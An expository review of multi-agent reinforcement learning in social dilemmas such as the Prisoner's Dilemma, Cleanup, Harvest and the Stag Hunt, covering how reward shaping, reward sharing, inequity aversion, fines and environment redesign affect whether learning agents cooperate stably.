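# Shaped rewards and environment redesign as routes to stable cooperation among learning agents

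## What is the problem, and what would count as stable cooperation?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of computer programs, or agents, that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners. Much of the field concerns mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. In fishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but the fishery collapses if every boat does so.

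Agents that learn only from their own rewards tend to end up in mutual defection. Designers have tried to prevent this by changing what the agents are rewarded for or by changing the environment they learn in.

### Why learners drift to defection

The simplest social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, a player earns:

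| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns two points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and one point more if the other defects. So two sensible players of a single round both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Reinforcement learning reaches the same place without any reasoning about the other player. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that takes it from observations to actions, and learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the sum of future rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s, and corrects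 it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, worked with independent learners, each of which learns from its own rewards and treats the others as part of its surroundings. When two such agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds, an agent whose partner cooperates with probability p earns 3p on average by cooperating and 1 + 4p by defecting. Defecting always earns more, by 1 + p. If both agents start by choosing at random, they average 2.25 points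 a round. As each learns that defecting earns more, it defects more often and reduces the other's earnings, until both earn 1 point a round.

Mutual defection is hard for learning agents to escape. *Learned Collusion* (2023) explains that an agent's occasional experiments against a partner that mostly defects only confirm that defection is the best option.

Learning agents do not always drift toward defection. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that cooperation does appear between Q-learners that give weight to past experience and look far ahead. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that an agent with a one-round memory, playing against a copy of itself, can move from constant defection to a cooperative policy.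 But for the payoffs in the table, their proof would require a discount factor above (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so it does not apply.

Differences between the learners can also affect whether they cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 selfish learners in a repeated game. When all of them learned at the same rate, the population converged on unconditional defection, but when the rates varied, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections. So selfish learners can cooperate given the right payoffs, memory or mixture of learners, but a designer cannot count on having these conditions.

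### Two test worlds

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a single move, but a fishing crew cooperates through how it fishes over a whole season. Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma to model this kind of cooperation, as a pattern of behaviour over many steps in a simulated world. To check that a world contains a dilemma, they train some policies to cooperate and others to defect, run them against each other, and enter the average returns in a payoff table. Mutual cooperation must yield a higher return than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or the average of exploiting and being exploited. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed, fear, or both, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator yields a higher return than cooperating with one, and fear means that defecting against a defector yields a higher return than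 being exploited by one.

The experiments often use two such worlds. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave the version that later work treats as standard. Five agents move about a grid, see only the squares near them, and earn 1 point for each apple they collect.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field fed by a separate river. Waste builds up in the river and slows their growth, and once it reaches a certain level, no apples grow. Every episode starts at that level, so no agent earns any reward until one leaves the field to clean the river. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and the agents that stayed in the field eat the apples that then grow.

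In Harvest, the difficulty is restraint. A picked apple can regrow only if other apples remain within two squares of it. The chance per step is 5% with three or more neighbours, 2% with two, 0.5% with one and zero with none. An apple in a full patch therefore grows back after about 20 steps on average, while an apple with a single neighbour takes about 200. A stripped patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. The agent that takes the last apple gains a point immediately, but the whole group loses all the apples the patch would have grown.

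Agents have different reasons to defect in Harvest and Cleanup. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of fast re-implementations, found fear in the open-field version of Harvest, where restraint benefits an agent if everyone shows it but not if others strip the patches. In Cleanup it found greed, since an agent does best when enough others clean, by leaving the work to them. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports that fear is absent from its own variant of Cleanup, because a lone cleaner among defectors still earns more than a defector does when nobody cleans. That variant is therefore not an exact Prisoner's Dilemma, and its main problem is that agents may leave the cleaning to others.

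Independent learners do badly in both Cleanup and open Harvest. In Guo and colleagues' runs, agents that learned from their own rewards had an average return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest. Agents that all received one common reward averaged 970 in Cleanup and 420 in open Harvest.

Agents in both worlds also carry a tagging beam. In Hughes and colleagues' version, a hit takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, and a miss has no penalty. Other versions use a time-out instead. A hit removes the target for 25 steps in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) and for 50 steps in the *Melting Pot 2.0* version of Cleanup (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022). This difference matters when comparing results because a fined agent can keep picking apples, whereas a time-out stops it from picking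 and gives the apples time to regrow.

### Two remedies, and a case on the border

Formally, each of these worlds is a Markov game, which consists of a set of agents, the possible states, the actions open to each agent, what each agent observes, a rule that produces the next state from the current one and all the agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent.

Reward shaping changes the reward function. The designer adds an intrinsic reward, such as a term that rises when others do well, to the extrinsic reward from the game, and the agent learns from the sum. Environment redesign leaves the agents' goals alone and changes who meets whom, what agents know about one another, what they can do, or the rules of the game. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between reward shaping and "game extensions", which give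 agents new actions such as proposing a binding agreement.

A fine can fall on either side of this line. Suppose the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma subtract 3 points for every defection. Defecting then earns 2 against a cooperator and −2 against a defector, and cooperating is the better reply to both. Now suppose the designer leaves the original rules alone and instead gives both agents an intrinsic penalty of 3 for defecting. The learning algorithm receives the same numbers in both cases, so it updates in the same way.

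A fine and an intrinsic penalty still differ in two ways. The fine is part of the environment and applies to any agent that enters it, while the intrinsic penalty affects only the agents that have it. The fine also comes out of extrinsic reward, so it lowers the collective return, which is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards in an episode. The first difference makes it reasonable to class a fine as environment redesign, although it acts on the learner as a reward. With the tagging beam, no rule imposes the fine, so another agent has to learn to fire the beam. Gifts of reward between agents are just as hard to classify. Du and colleagues describe gifting as a game extension in one passage and list it under other-regarding preferences in another.

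### Four tests of stability

A large enough reward or penalty will make almost any learning agent cooperate for a while. Cooperation is stable if it persists while agents keep learning and survives selfish newcomers, changed conditions or the end of the intervention. Cooperation can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others.

An outcome that looks stable can collapse as agents keep learning. Perolat and colleagues trained independent learners in an early form of Harvest. For about 900 episodes the agents wandered, picked apples as they came across them, and collected nearly as much as they ever would. Then they became good at picking and stocks collapsed. At the low point, they gathered less than half of what they had when acting at random. An experimenter who stopped at episode 800 would have reported a thriving commons. The same thing can happen with much newer systems. *Avalon-M1*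 (2026) describes a model trained on collective rewards and then tested on a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot. The model's contributions peaked at 81% of its endowment at training step 100 and fell to 31% by step 150. In a version of the game with a punishment stage, they stayed between 94% and 97%.

The second test is to add a selfish agent. A related idea in evolutionary game theory is the evolutionarily stable strategy, which resists invasion by alternatives. Agapiou and colleagues built a direct version of the test for Cleanup, in which four trained agents share the world with three unfamiliar ones that eat apples and never clean. The trained agents must do all the cleaning and still get back to the field before the apples are gone. Only their returns count toward the score, so feeding the free riders earns no credit. Defectors can do even more harm in Open Harvest,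 where Guo and colleagues found that a single one could severely reduce everyone else's returns, usually by taking the last apple in a patch.

Conditions can also change, through a different group size or a sudden shock. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), groups of two to four learners in Harvest maintained good outcomes in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven collapsed. This is because an agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, while the harm from slower regrowth is shared among more agents as the group grows. Success only in groups of four is therefore weak evidence for a remedy. For shocks, Wolfe and Plotkin show that cooperation in their population can recover from a disturbance when learning rates vary, and prove that it cannot when all the rates are equal.

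The last question is whether cooperation survives the end of the intervention. Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have learned to cooperate under a fine of 3. Once the fine is removed, the old payoffs return. The next time an agent tries defecting, it earns 5 instead of the 3 it earned by cooperating, and the drift toward defection begins again. Cooperation outlasts the fine only if something else has changed in the meantime, for example if the agents have learned to answer defection with defection. Training a second group without the intervention doesn't adequately test this, because agents that never had the intervention may behave quite differently from agents that had it and lost it. Perolat and colleagues made this kind of comparison by disabling the tagging beam, and the agents learned much less sustainable policies. The steady contributions in *Avalon-M1* don't settle the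 question either, since the punishment stage was still in place.

### Three things to measure

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, and proposed four measures: efficiency (the total reward), equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality), sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, agents collect their rewards) and peace (how much time agents spend free of time-outs). Researchers still use these measures, for example in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026). Many also report a cooperation rate, which is how often agents act in the way that counts as cooperative in that world.

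A high cooperation rate, a high collective return and low inequality are separate measures of success, and they do not always occur together, even in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Outcome | Cooperation rate | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100% | 6 | 1 |
| One defects | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0% | 2 | 1 |

Equality is perfect in the best outcome and in the worst. Collective return hardly falls when one player exploits the other.

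In the larger worlds, the measures can move in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues score cooperation in Harvest by the number of apples left on the map. In the open version, agents with a strongly altruistic intrinsic reward left about 38 apples, while agents trained on a common reward left 24. But the altruistic agents had a return of 255, compared with 420 for the common-reward agents, because they left apples for others to pick and too few were picked.

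Looking only at the harvest can also make agents seem cooperative when they are not. After the collapse in Perolat and colleagues' experiment, efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their starting level, while peace declined. The agents had learned to remove each other from the game, and with fewer agents picking, the apples recovered. *Gossip Agents* (2026) attributes sustainability in Harvest to this exclusion of rivals rather than to voluntary restraint.

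Fines also create a gap between what a group produces and what it keeps. Each hit with the standard fining beam destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples. In Hughes and colleagues' Harvest runs, agents with a built-in aversion to earning less than others policed overpicking well enough to keep the apples growing, but they lost huge amounts of what they earned to fines.

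## How far must the game change before cooperation pays?

With Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator and 1 point by defecting against a defector. A remedy has to outweigh these gains. Under the strictest standard, it must make cooperation dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. A weaker standard requires only that mutual cooperation become an equilibrium, so that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone.

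### Giving weight to the other player's payoff

Suppose each agent gives weight s to its own payoff and 1 − s to the other's. At s = 1 it is selfish, and at s = 0.5 it values both payoffs equally. The outcomes are then worth:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 5s |
| **Defect** | 5s + 0(1 − s) = 5s | 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1 |

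Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5s, which means s < 0.6. Against a defector, it is better if 5 − 5s > 1, which means s < 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant when s is below 0.6, and defection is dominant when s is above 0.8.

When s is between 0.6 and 0.8, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, as in the game of Chicken. In two of the equilibria, one agent exploits the other, even though at s = 0.7, for example, it gives 30% of the weight to its partner's payoff. In the third, both choose at random. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, the average advantage of cooperating is p(3 − 5s) + (1 − p)(4 − 5s) = 4 − 5s − p, which is zero at the third equilibrium, so p = 4 − 5s. At s = 0.7, each agent then cooperates half the time and earns an average of 2.25 points a round.

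### Meeting one's own kind

Environment redesign can leave the payoffs alone and change who meets whom. Suppose some agents always cooperate and the rest always defect. Each agent meets its own kind with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of a population in which a share x cooperates. The average payoffs are:

- Cooperator: 3r + (1 − r)3x
- Defector: r + (1 − r)(5x + 1 − x) = 1 + 4x(1 − r)

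The cooperator's advantage is the difference, 3r − 1 − x(1 − r). When cooperators are very rare, x is close to 0 and they do better than defectors if r > 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and the advantage is close to 4r − 2, so cooperators still do better if r > 1/2. Between these values of r, the population settles on a mixture, with x = (3r − 1)/(1 − r). At r = 0.4, for example, a third of the agents cooperate.

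This calculation compares fixed types, but a learning agent can change its behaviour. In any single meeting, defecting still earns more reward. A selfish learner has a reason to cooperate only if cooperating now brings it better partners later, as it can under matchmaking rules that group agents by recent behaviour. It also has to learn that cooperating leads to better partners.

### Fining defectors

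If defectors expect to pay a fine f, defecting earns 5 − f against a cooperator and 1 − f against a defector. Cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector. Cooperating is therefore better against a defector when f > 1 and against a cooperator when f > 2, so it is dominant when f > 2. When f is between 1 and 2, the agents are again in a game of Chicken.

Whether a fine deters defection depends on the expected fine per defection. A 10-point fine imposed on one defection in five has an expected value of exactly 2 points, so it would have to be slightly larger or more frequent to work. This calculation leaves out who catches the defectors and who funds the enforcement.

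### Playing again

Now suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with probability d. Both use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. A player that keeps cooperating expects to earn:

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

A player that defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, which gives:

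5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both choices earn an average total of 6 points. A learner's discount factor has the same effect as d, because it also reduces the value of later rounds.

A large enough fine, or a large enough weight on the other player's payoff, removes mutual defection as an equilibrium. Repetition does not remove it, because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too, however large d is. Repetition only adds a second, cooperative equilibrium, so a player's best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do.

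The expectation needed can also be calculated. If the partner uses grim trigger, using it too earns (4d − 2)/(1 − d) more than always defecting. If the partner always defects, grim trigger loses 1 point in the first round. It is therefore the better choice when the chance p of a grim-trigger partner satisfies:

p > (1 − d)/(3d − 1)

At d = 0.5, the player would have to be certain that its partner is willing to cooperate. The probability must exceed one half at d = 0.6, one fifth at 0.75, and about 6% at 0.9. Economists call this critical probability the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. Cooperation is therefore unlikely in a game just past the threshold of 0.5, because even slight doubt about the partner makes defection the better choice.

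### Shaping that cannot remove a dilemma

Some forms of reward shaping never move a game toward these thresholds. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When an agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Harvest, the potential might be the number of apples on the map. Agents would lose reward as the apples ran out and regain it as the apples grew back.

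These extra rewards cancel over an episode, except for one term. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by γ, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the first step's γΦ(s₁). If the potential is zero once the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Since the agent cannot change the starting state, its policies keep the same ranking.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011, showing that the game's equilibria also stay the same. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this shaping adds the same number to all four cells of the payoff table, so defection remains dominant. Rewarding each agent partly for the other's payoff can remove the dilemma because that bonus differs between cooperating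 and defecting.

Potential-based shaping can still affect what agents try early in training, and therefore which equilibrium they reach. That could help agents reach cooperation in a repeated game with d above 0.5, where a cooperative equilibrium already exists, but not in a game whose only equilibrium is mutual defection.

### How much reward must agents share?

Agents can also share the rewards they receive. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) analysed agreements in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. For two players, this creates the same incentives as the weights above, but the agents actually transfer reward to each other. Unlike a fine, these transfers do not reduce the collective return.

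Willis and colleagues define a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while cooperation is dominant. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator pays 4, so each player gains 1 point by defecting and gives the other player 3 points by cooperating. The self-interest level is 0.75, compared with 0.6 if exploiting a cooperator paid 5.

As the group grows, each player must keep a smaller share of its own rewards for cooperation to pay. Suppose there are n players and cooperating still produces 3 points for the others. A cooperator gives up 1 point, of which it would have kept a share s, and receives a fraction (1 − s)/(n − 1) of the 3 points it produced. Cooperation pays if 3(1 − s)/(n − 1) > s, or s < 3/(n + 2). Three players can each keep up to 60% of their rewards, seven can keep a third, and a hundred can keep only about 3%.

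But sharing equally can be wasteful. Suppose the players stand in a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour. Each player then needs to give part of its reward only to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, and Willis and colleagues show that a quarter is enough, however large the ring. If everyone's cooperation benefits everyone else equally, no arrangement does better than equal sharing. The share of reward that players in a large group must give away therefore depends heavily on who affects whom.

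These agreements must be binding, and the players must value the shared reward equally. Even then, some players may have no reason to sign. In Chicken, a player that expects the other to cooperate would gain more by exploiting that cooperation than by agreeing to share.

In worlds such as Harvest and Cleanup, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a test that starts from selfish behaviour. The experimenters first trained seven agents on their own rewards, then made them share more and more until the collective return was statistically no worse than the best measured. Agents could keep 29% of their rewards in Harvest and 25% in Cleanup. At these levels, an agent values an apple that another agent eats two fifths as much as one it eats itself in Harvest, and half as much in Cleanup.

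Sharing also changed how the agents divided the work in Cleanup. In one recorded run, three selfish agents cleaned at the start, left when apples appeared, and came back only when the apples ran out. After training with shared rewards, one of them cleaned full time and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

Guo and colleagues tested sharing in nine worlds. Their ratio is the value an agent places on another's reward relative to its own, so 0 means selfish and 1 means that all agents have a common reward. Five of the worlds show how much the results vary. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. The closed version of Harvest divides the apples between two rooms. The average returns were:

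| World | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Closed Harvest | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Open Harvest | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest ratio at which agents achieved at least 95% of the best return. It was 0.25 in Coop Mining, 0.5 in Cleanup and 0.75 in closed Harvest, while open Harvest and Gift Refinement needed a fully common reward.

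The two experiments gave consistent results for Cleanup but not for open Harvest, where a ratio of 0.4 was enough in one and 0.75 fell just short in the other. They used different maps and training. The agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* had first learned to harvest alone and then in gradually larger groups. A level estimated by training agents depends on the learners as well as the game, unlike the 0.6 in the payoff table.

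### Why learners may still defect

The thresholds show which behaviour yields the most reward once an agent knows the consequences of its actions, but a learner has to discover those consequences while the other agents keep changing their behaviour.

Credit assignment, or working out which action led to a reward, gets harder when agents share a common reward, because most of what each agent receives then comes from what others do. Some agents may do nothing and still be rewarded. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is why Cleanup had a return of 1,780 at a ratio of 0.5 but only 970 with a common reward. In the seven-agent Harvest experiment, agents with a fully shared reward together collected less than one trained agent did alone. Increasing reward sharing past the threshold can therefore lower the return.

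Delay causes a similar problem. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* includes a world where eating a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and eating a green one gives 2 points that all five agents share. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow. Even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green mushrooms, because it gets a share when the others eat the new ones. But that benefit comes many steps later, and agents that started in the full group ate almost nothing but red. Agents learned to eat green mushrooms only when the experimenters began with one agent and added the others gradually.

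Exploration can also fail. Random moves rarely clean the river in Cleanup for long enough to make apples grow, so an agent may never learn that cleaning is useful. The experiment that estimated the 25% level for Cleanup avoided this problem by starting with an agent that already knew how to clean and harvest. The estimate therefore shows how much sharing makes trained agents willing to clean, but gives little evidence about whether untrained agents would discover cleaning.

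More exploration sometimes reduces cooperation. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that all used one neural network and found that, with the payoffs fixed, cooperation fell steadily as exploration increased. Changing the network's size, the discount factor or the learning method altered the level of cooperation at low exploration, but none of these changes stopped the decline.

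Even agents that explore well may settle on the worse equilibrium. Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, placed two learners on a small grid with a stag and some plants. Each agent earned 25 points if they caught the stag together and 2 for eating a plant, but lost 1 for meeting the stag alone. If the game were a single choice between hunting and eating plants, hunting would be the better choice whenever the partner hunted with a probability above 3/26, about 12%. But in three of the eight versions, the agents almost always ate plants and earned about 4 points between them, compared with 50 for hunting together. The stag moved at random in all three, which made it harder for the agents to reach it together.

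Sharing rewards does not always determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Willis and colleagues constructed a three-player game in which the group earns most when exactly two players cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but it gives no player a reason to be the one that defects. Unequal sharing can make one of these outcomes dominant if the players first agree on their roles. Agents in Cleanup face a similar problem, since some have to clean while others pick.

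### Learners well past the threshold

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared Q-learners with people in twelve versions of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the discount factor and the reward for mutual cooperation, and kept the other payoffs at 50, 25 and 12. For each version they trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners with a one-round memory, usually until neither policy had changed for 100 million rounds. They then recorded another 1,000 rounds. The human results came from 240 new participants and from earlier laboratory experiments.

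Permanent retaliation, known as grim trigger, could sustain cooperation in eleven of the twelve versions of the game. People cooperated more than the Q-learners in all twelve, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The gap was largest with a cooperation reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.75, where people cooperated about 60% of the time and the Q-learners 0.35%. Yet cooperation was an equilibrium of that game by a wide margin. Grim trigger needs a discount factor of only 0.4 to sustain it, and at 0.75 a player prefers cooperation if the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is above 27%.

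Cooperation is generally more likely the further a game lies beyond the grim-trigger threshold. *On the Emergence of Cooperation* (2022) also links the two among Q-learners. In Kasberger and colleagues' experiment, cooperation rose to 66% with a reward of 48 and a discount factor of 0.9, but fell to 60% when the discount factor rose to 0.95.

The decline comes from a strategy that cooperates only after both players have defected. Two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. Either could gain by defecting when the other cooperates, so this is not an equilibrium. Q-learners can arrive at it by accident. While both defect, their estimated value of defecting may fall below their estimate for cooperating, which they have hardly tried. If both switch at about the same time, they each receive the reward for mutual cooperation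 and learn to cooperate again after mutual defection. In the self-play proof by Bertrand and colleagues, agents pass through this strategy on the way to lasting cooperation, provided that their starting estimates are optimistic.

The effect of exploration depended on the game. When Kasberger and colleagues increased it fiftyfold, the Q-learners cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of at least 40. With a reward of 40 and a discount factor of 0.9, their cooperation fell from about 39% to 20%. When the researchers regularly reshuffled partners within groups of ten, as in the human experiments, cooperation stayed below 10% in every version except the two with a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of at least 40.

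The human players had a lifetime of experience in cooperating and could guess at each other's intentions. The comparison shows that cooperation was achievable in games where the algorithms failed to learn it, but not that Q-learning can never match people.

*Oases of Cooperation* (Barnett and Burden, 2022) tested two kinds of deep learner with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. In games of exactly 100 rounds, DQN agents reliably learned to defect, and PPO agents defected most of the time. Theory predicts defection when the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both players defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 99, and so on back to the start.

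Ending the game at a random round did not help. Barnett and Burden take this as evidence that learners have trouble reaching a cooperative equilibrium that theory allows. But their games could not last beyond 100 rounds, and agents that saw the full history could tell when they had reached that limit. Strictly, the argument that rules out cooperation in a game of fixed length therefore still applied, so this failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

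Shortening the agents' memory worked better, but only with certain settings. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.000001, PPO agents that saw only the previous round learned to cooperate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, one agent learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but the other learned to defect, so the pair mostly defected. The payoffs and the discount factor were the same in both cases, so no threshold calculated from them could predict the difference.

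Barnett and Burden also tried training agents to cooperate before pairing them with each other. DQN agents that had learned to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat player quickly learned to defect once paired. PPO agents did better after training against an opponent that played tit-for-tat until a random point and then defected. Once paired, they learned policies that cooperated in about 90% of the situations tested. But these policies no longer resembled tit-for-tat, so a defector could have exploited them.

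## Do built-in social rewards make learning agents cooperate?

Intrinsic social rewards depend on other agents, for example on how much they earn. In a payoff table, a large enough weight on the other player's payoff makes cooperation dominant. The effect on learning agents is harder to predict, because the same reward can produce cooperation in one environment and have no effect in another.

### Sharing in a partner's reward

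The simplest social reward is a share of what the partner earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used this formula:

U = (1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

Here α is the weight on the partner's reward. The test was the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage. In the basic version, hunting together gives each player 2 points, foraging always gives 1, and hunting alone gives less than foraging. Players may therefore forage out of fear that their partner won't hunt, but not out of greed, since nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, but agents have difficulty reaching it.

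Suppose a lone hunter loses 2 points. If a selfish agent expects its partner to hunt with probability p, hunting earns 2p − 2(1 − p) on average and foraging earns 1, so the agent hunts only if p is above 75%. An agent with α = 0.5 weights both players' payoffs equally, so an outcome with a lone hunter is worth (−2 + 1)/2 = −0.5 to it, whichever player hunts. Hunting is then worth 2p − 0.5(1 − p) and foraging is worth −0.5p + (1 − p), so the threshold falls to 37.5%. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that making either player more prosocial enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting.

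In their simulations of the two-player game, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. In groups of five, the effect depended on who played with whom. When four agents each played only with a central fifth agent, making that agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt. When all five played with one another, a single prosocial agent had little effect. In a game where the lowest effort in the group determined everyone's benefit, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

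The effect of making one agent prosocial also depended on how easily its partner could discover cooperation through exploration. In one grid world, the stag chased the nearest agent. Agents therefore usually met it alone and learned to avoid it, and making one of them prosocial made little difference. A prosocial agent helped more in a world where a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it and a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents. Once one agent waited for plants to mature, its partner could easily learn to wait as well.

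A self-interested owner therefore has a reason to give its agent a prosocial reward in a Stag Hunt, because the agent's own extrinsic reward rises if its partner learns to hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, an agent with α = 0.5 always cooperates, so a selfish partner learns to defect every time. The prosocial agent then earns 0 points a round, while a selfish agent in its place would earn 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that partners may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that even in a Stag Hunt, a selfish agent earns more against a partner that does not adapt.

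### Disliking unequal rewards

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a model of people who dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. Hughes and colleagues turned this model, called inequity aversion, into a reward for learning agents. In a group of N agents, agent i receives:

U = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

rᵢ is agent i's own reward, and each sum runs over all the other agents j. The first sum counts only agents that earn more than agent i, so α sets how much agent i dislikes having less than others. The second counts only agents that earn less, so β sets how much it dislikes having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these two dislikes to envy and guilt.

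In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β to an inequity-averse agent, where β is the strength of its guilt. Cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3, which is better if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth −5α, where α is the strength of the agent's envy, so envy makes cooperating worse. Enough guilt can therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, as in the Stag Hunt, but no amount of guilt or envy makes cooperation dominant.

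In Harvest and Cleanup, agents pick apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade with time:

e(t) = γλ e(t − 1) + r(t)

The discount factor γ and a second number λ set how quickly old rewards fade from each agent's running total, which every agent can see. The best results came from α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Guilt adds up even with such a small β because an apple keeps causing it until the apple fades from the total. If γλ were 0.95, one apple would add 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 to the running total, summed over all later steps. An agent ahead of everyone else would then lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 point to guilt, the same as the reward for eating the apple. An envious agent would lose 5/4 × 20 = 25 points when one of four better-off rivals ate an apple.

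Envy gives agents in Harvest a reason to use the fining beam. The 50-point fine lowers the target's running total so much that the target stops causing envy for a while. The agents that have just picked the most apples cause the most envy, so they are the most likely targets, and they learn that fast picking leads to fines. A fine is also easier to connect to a particular action than a bare patch is, because the fine comes soon after the overpicking and the bare patch appears much later.

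One envious agent in a group of five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it could fine the other four. They then held back to avoid fines, although they had no social reward themselves. The main drawback was that the agents lost a lot of reward to fines. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt was too noisy a signal because the lead changed quickly with the layout of the apples.

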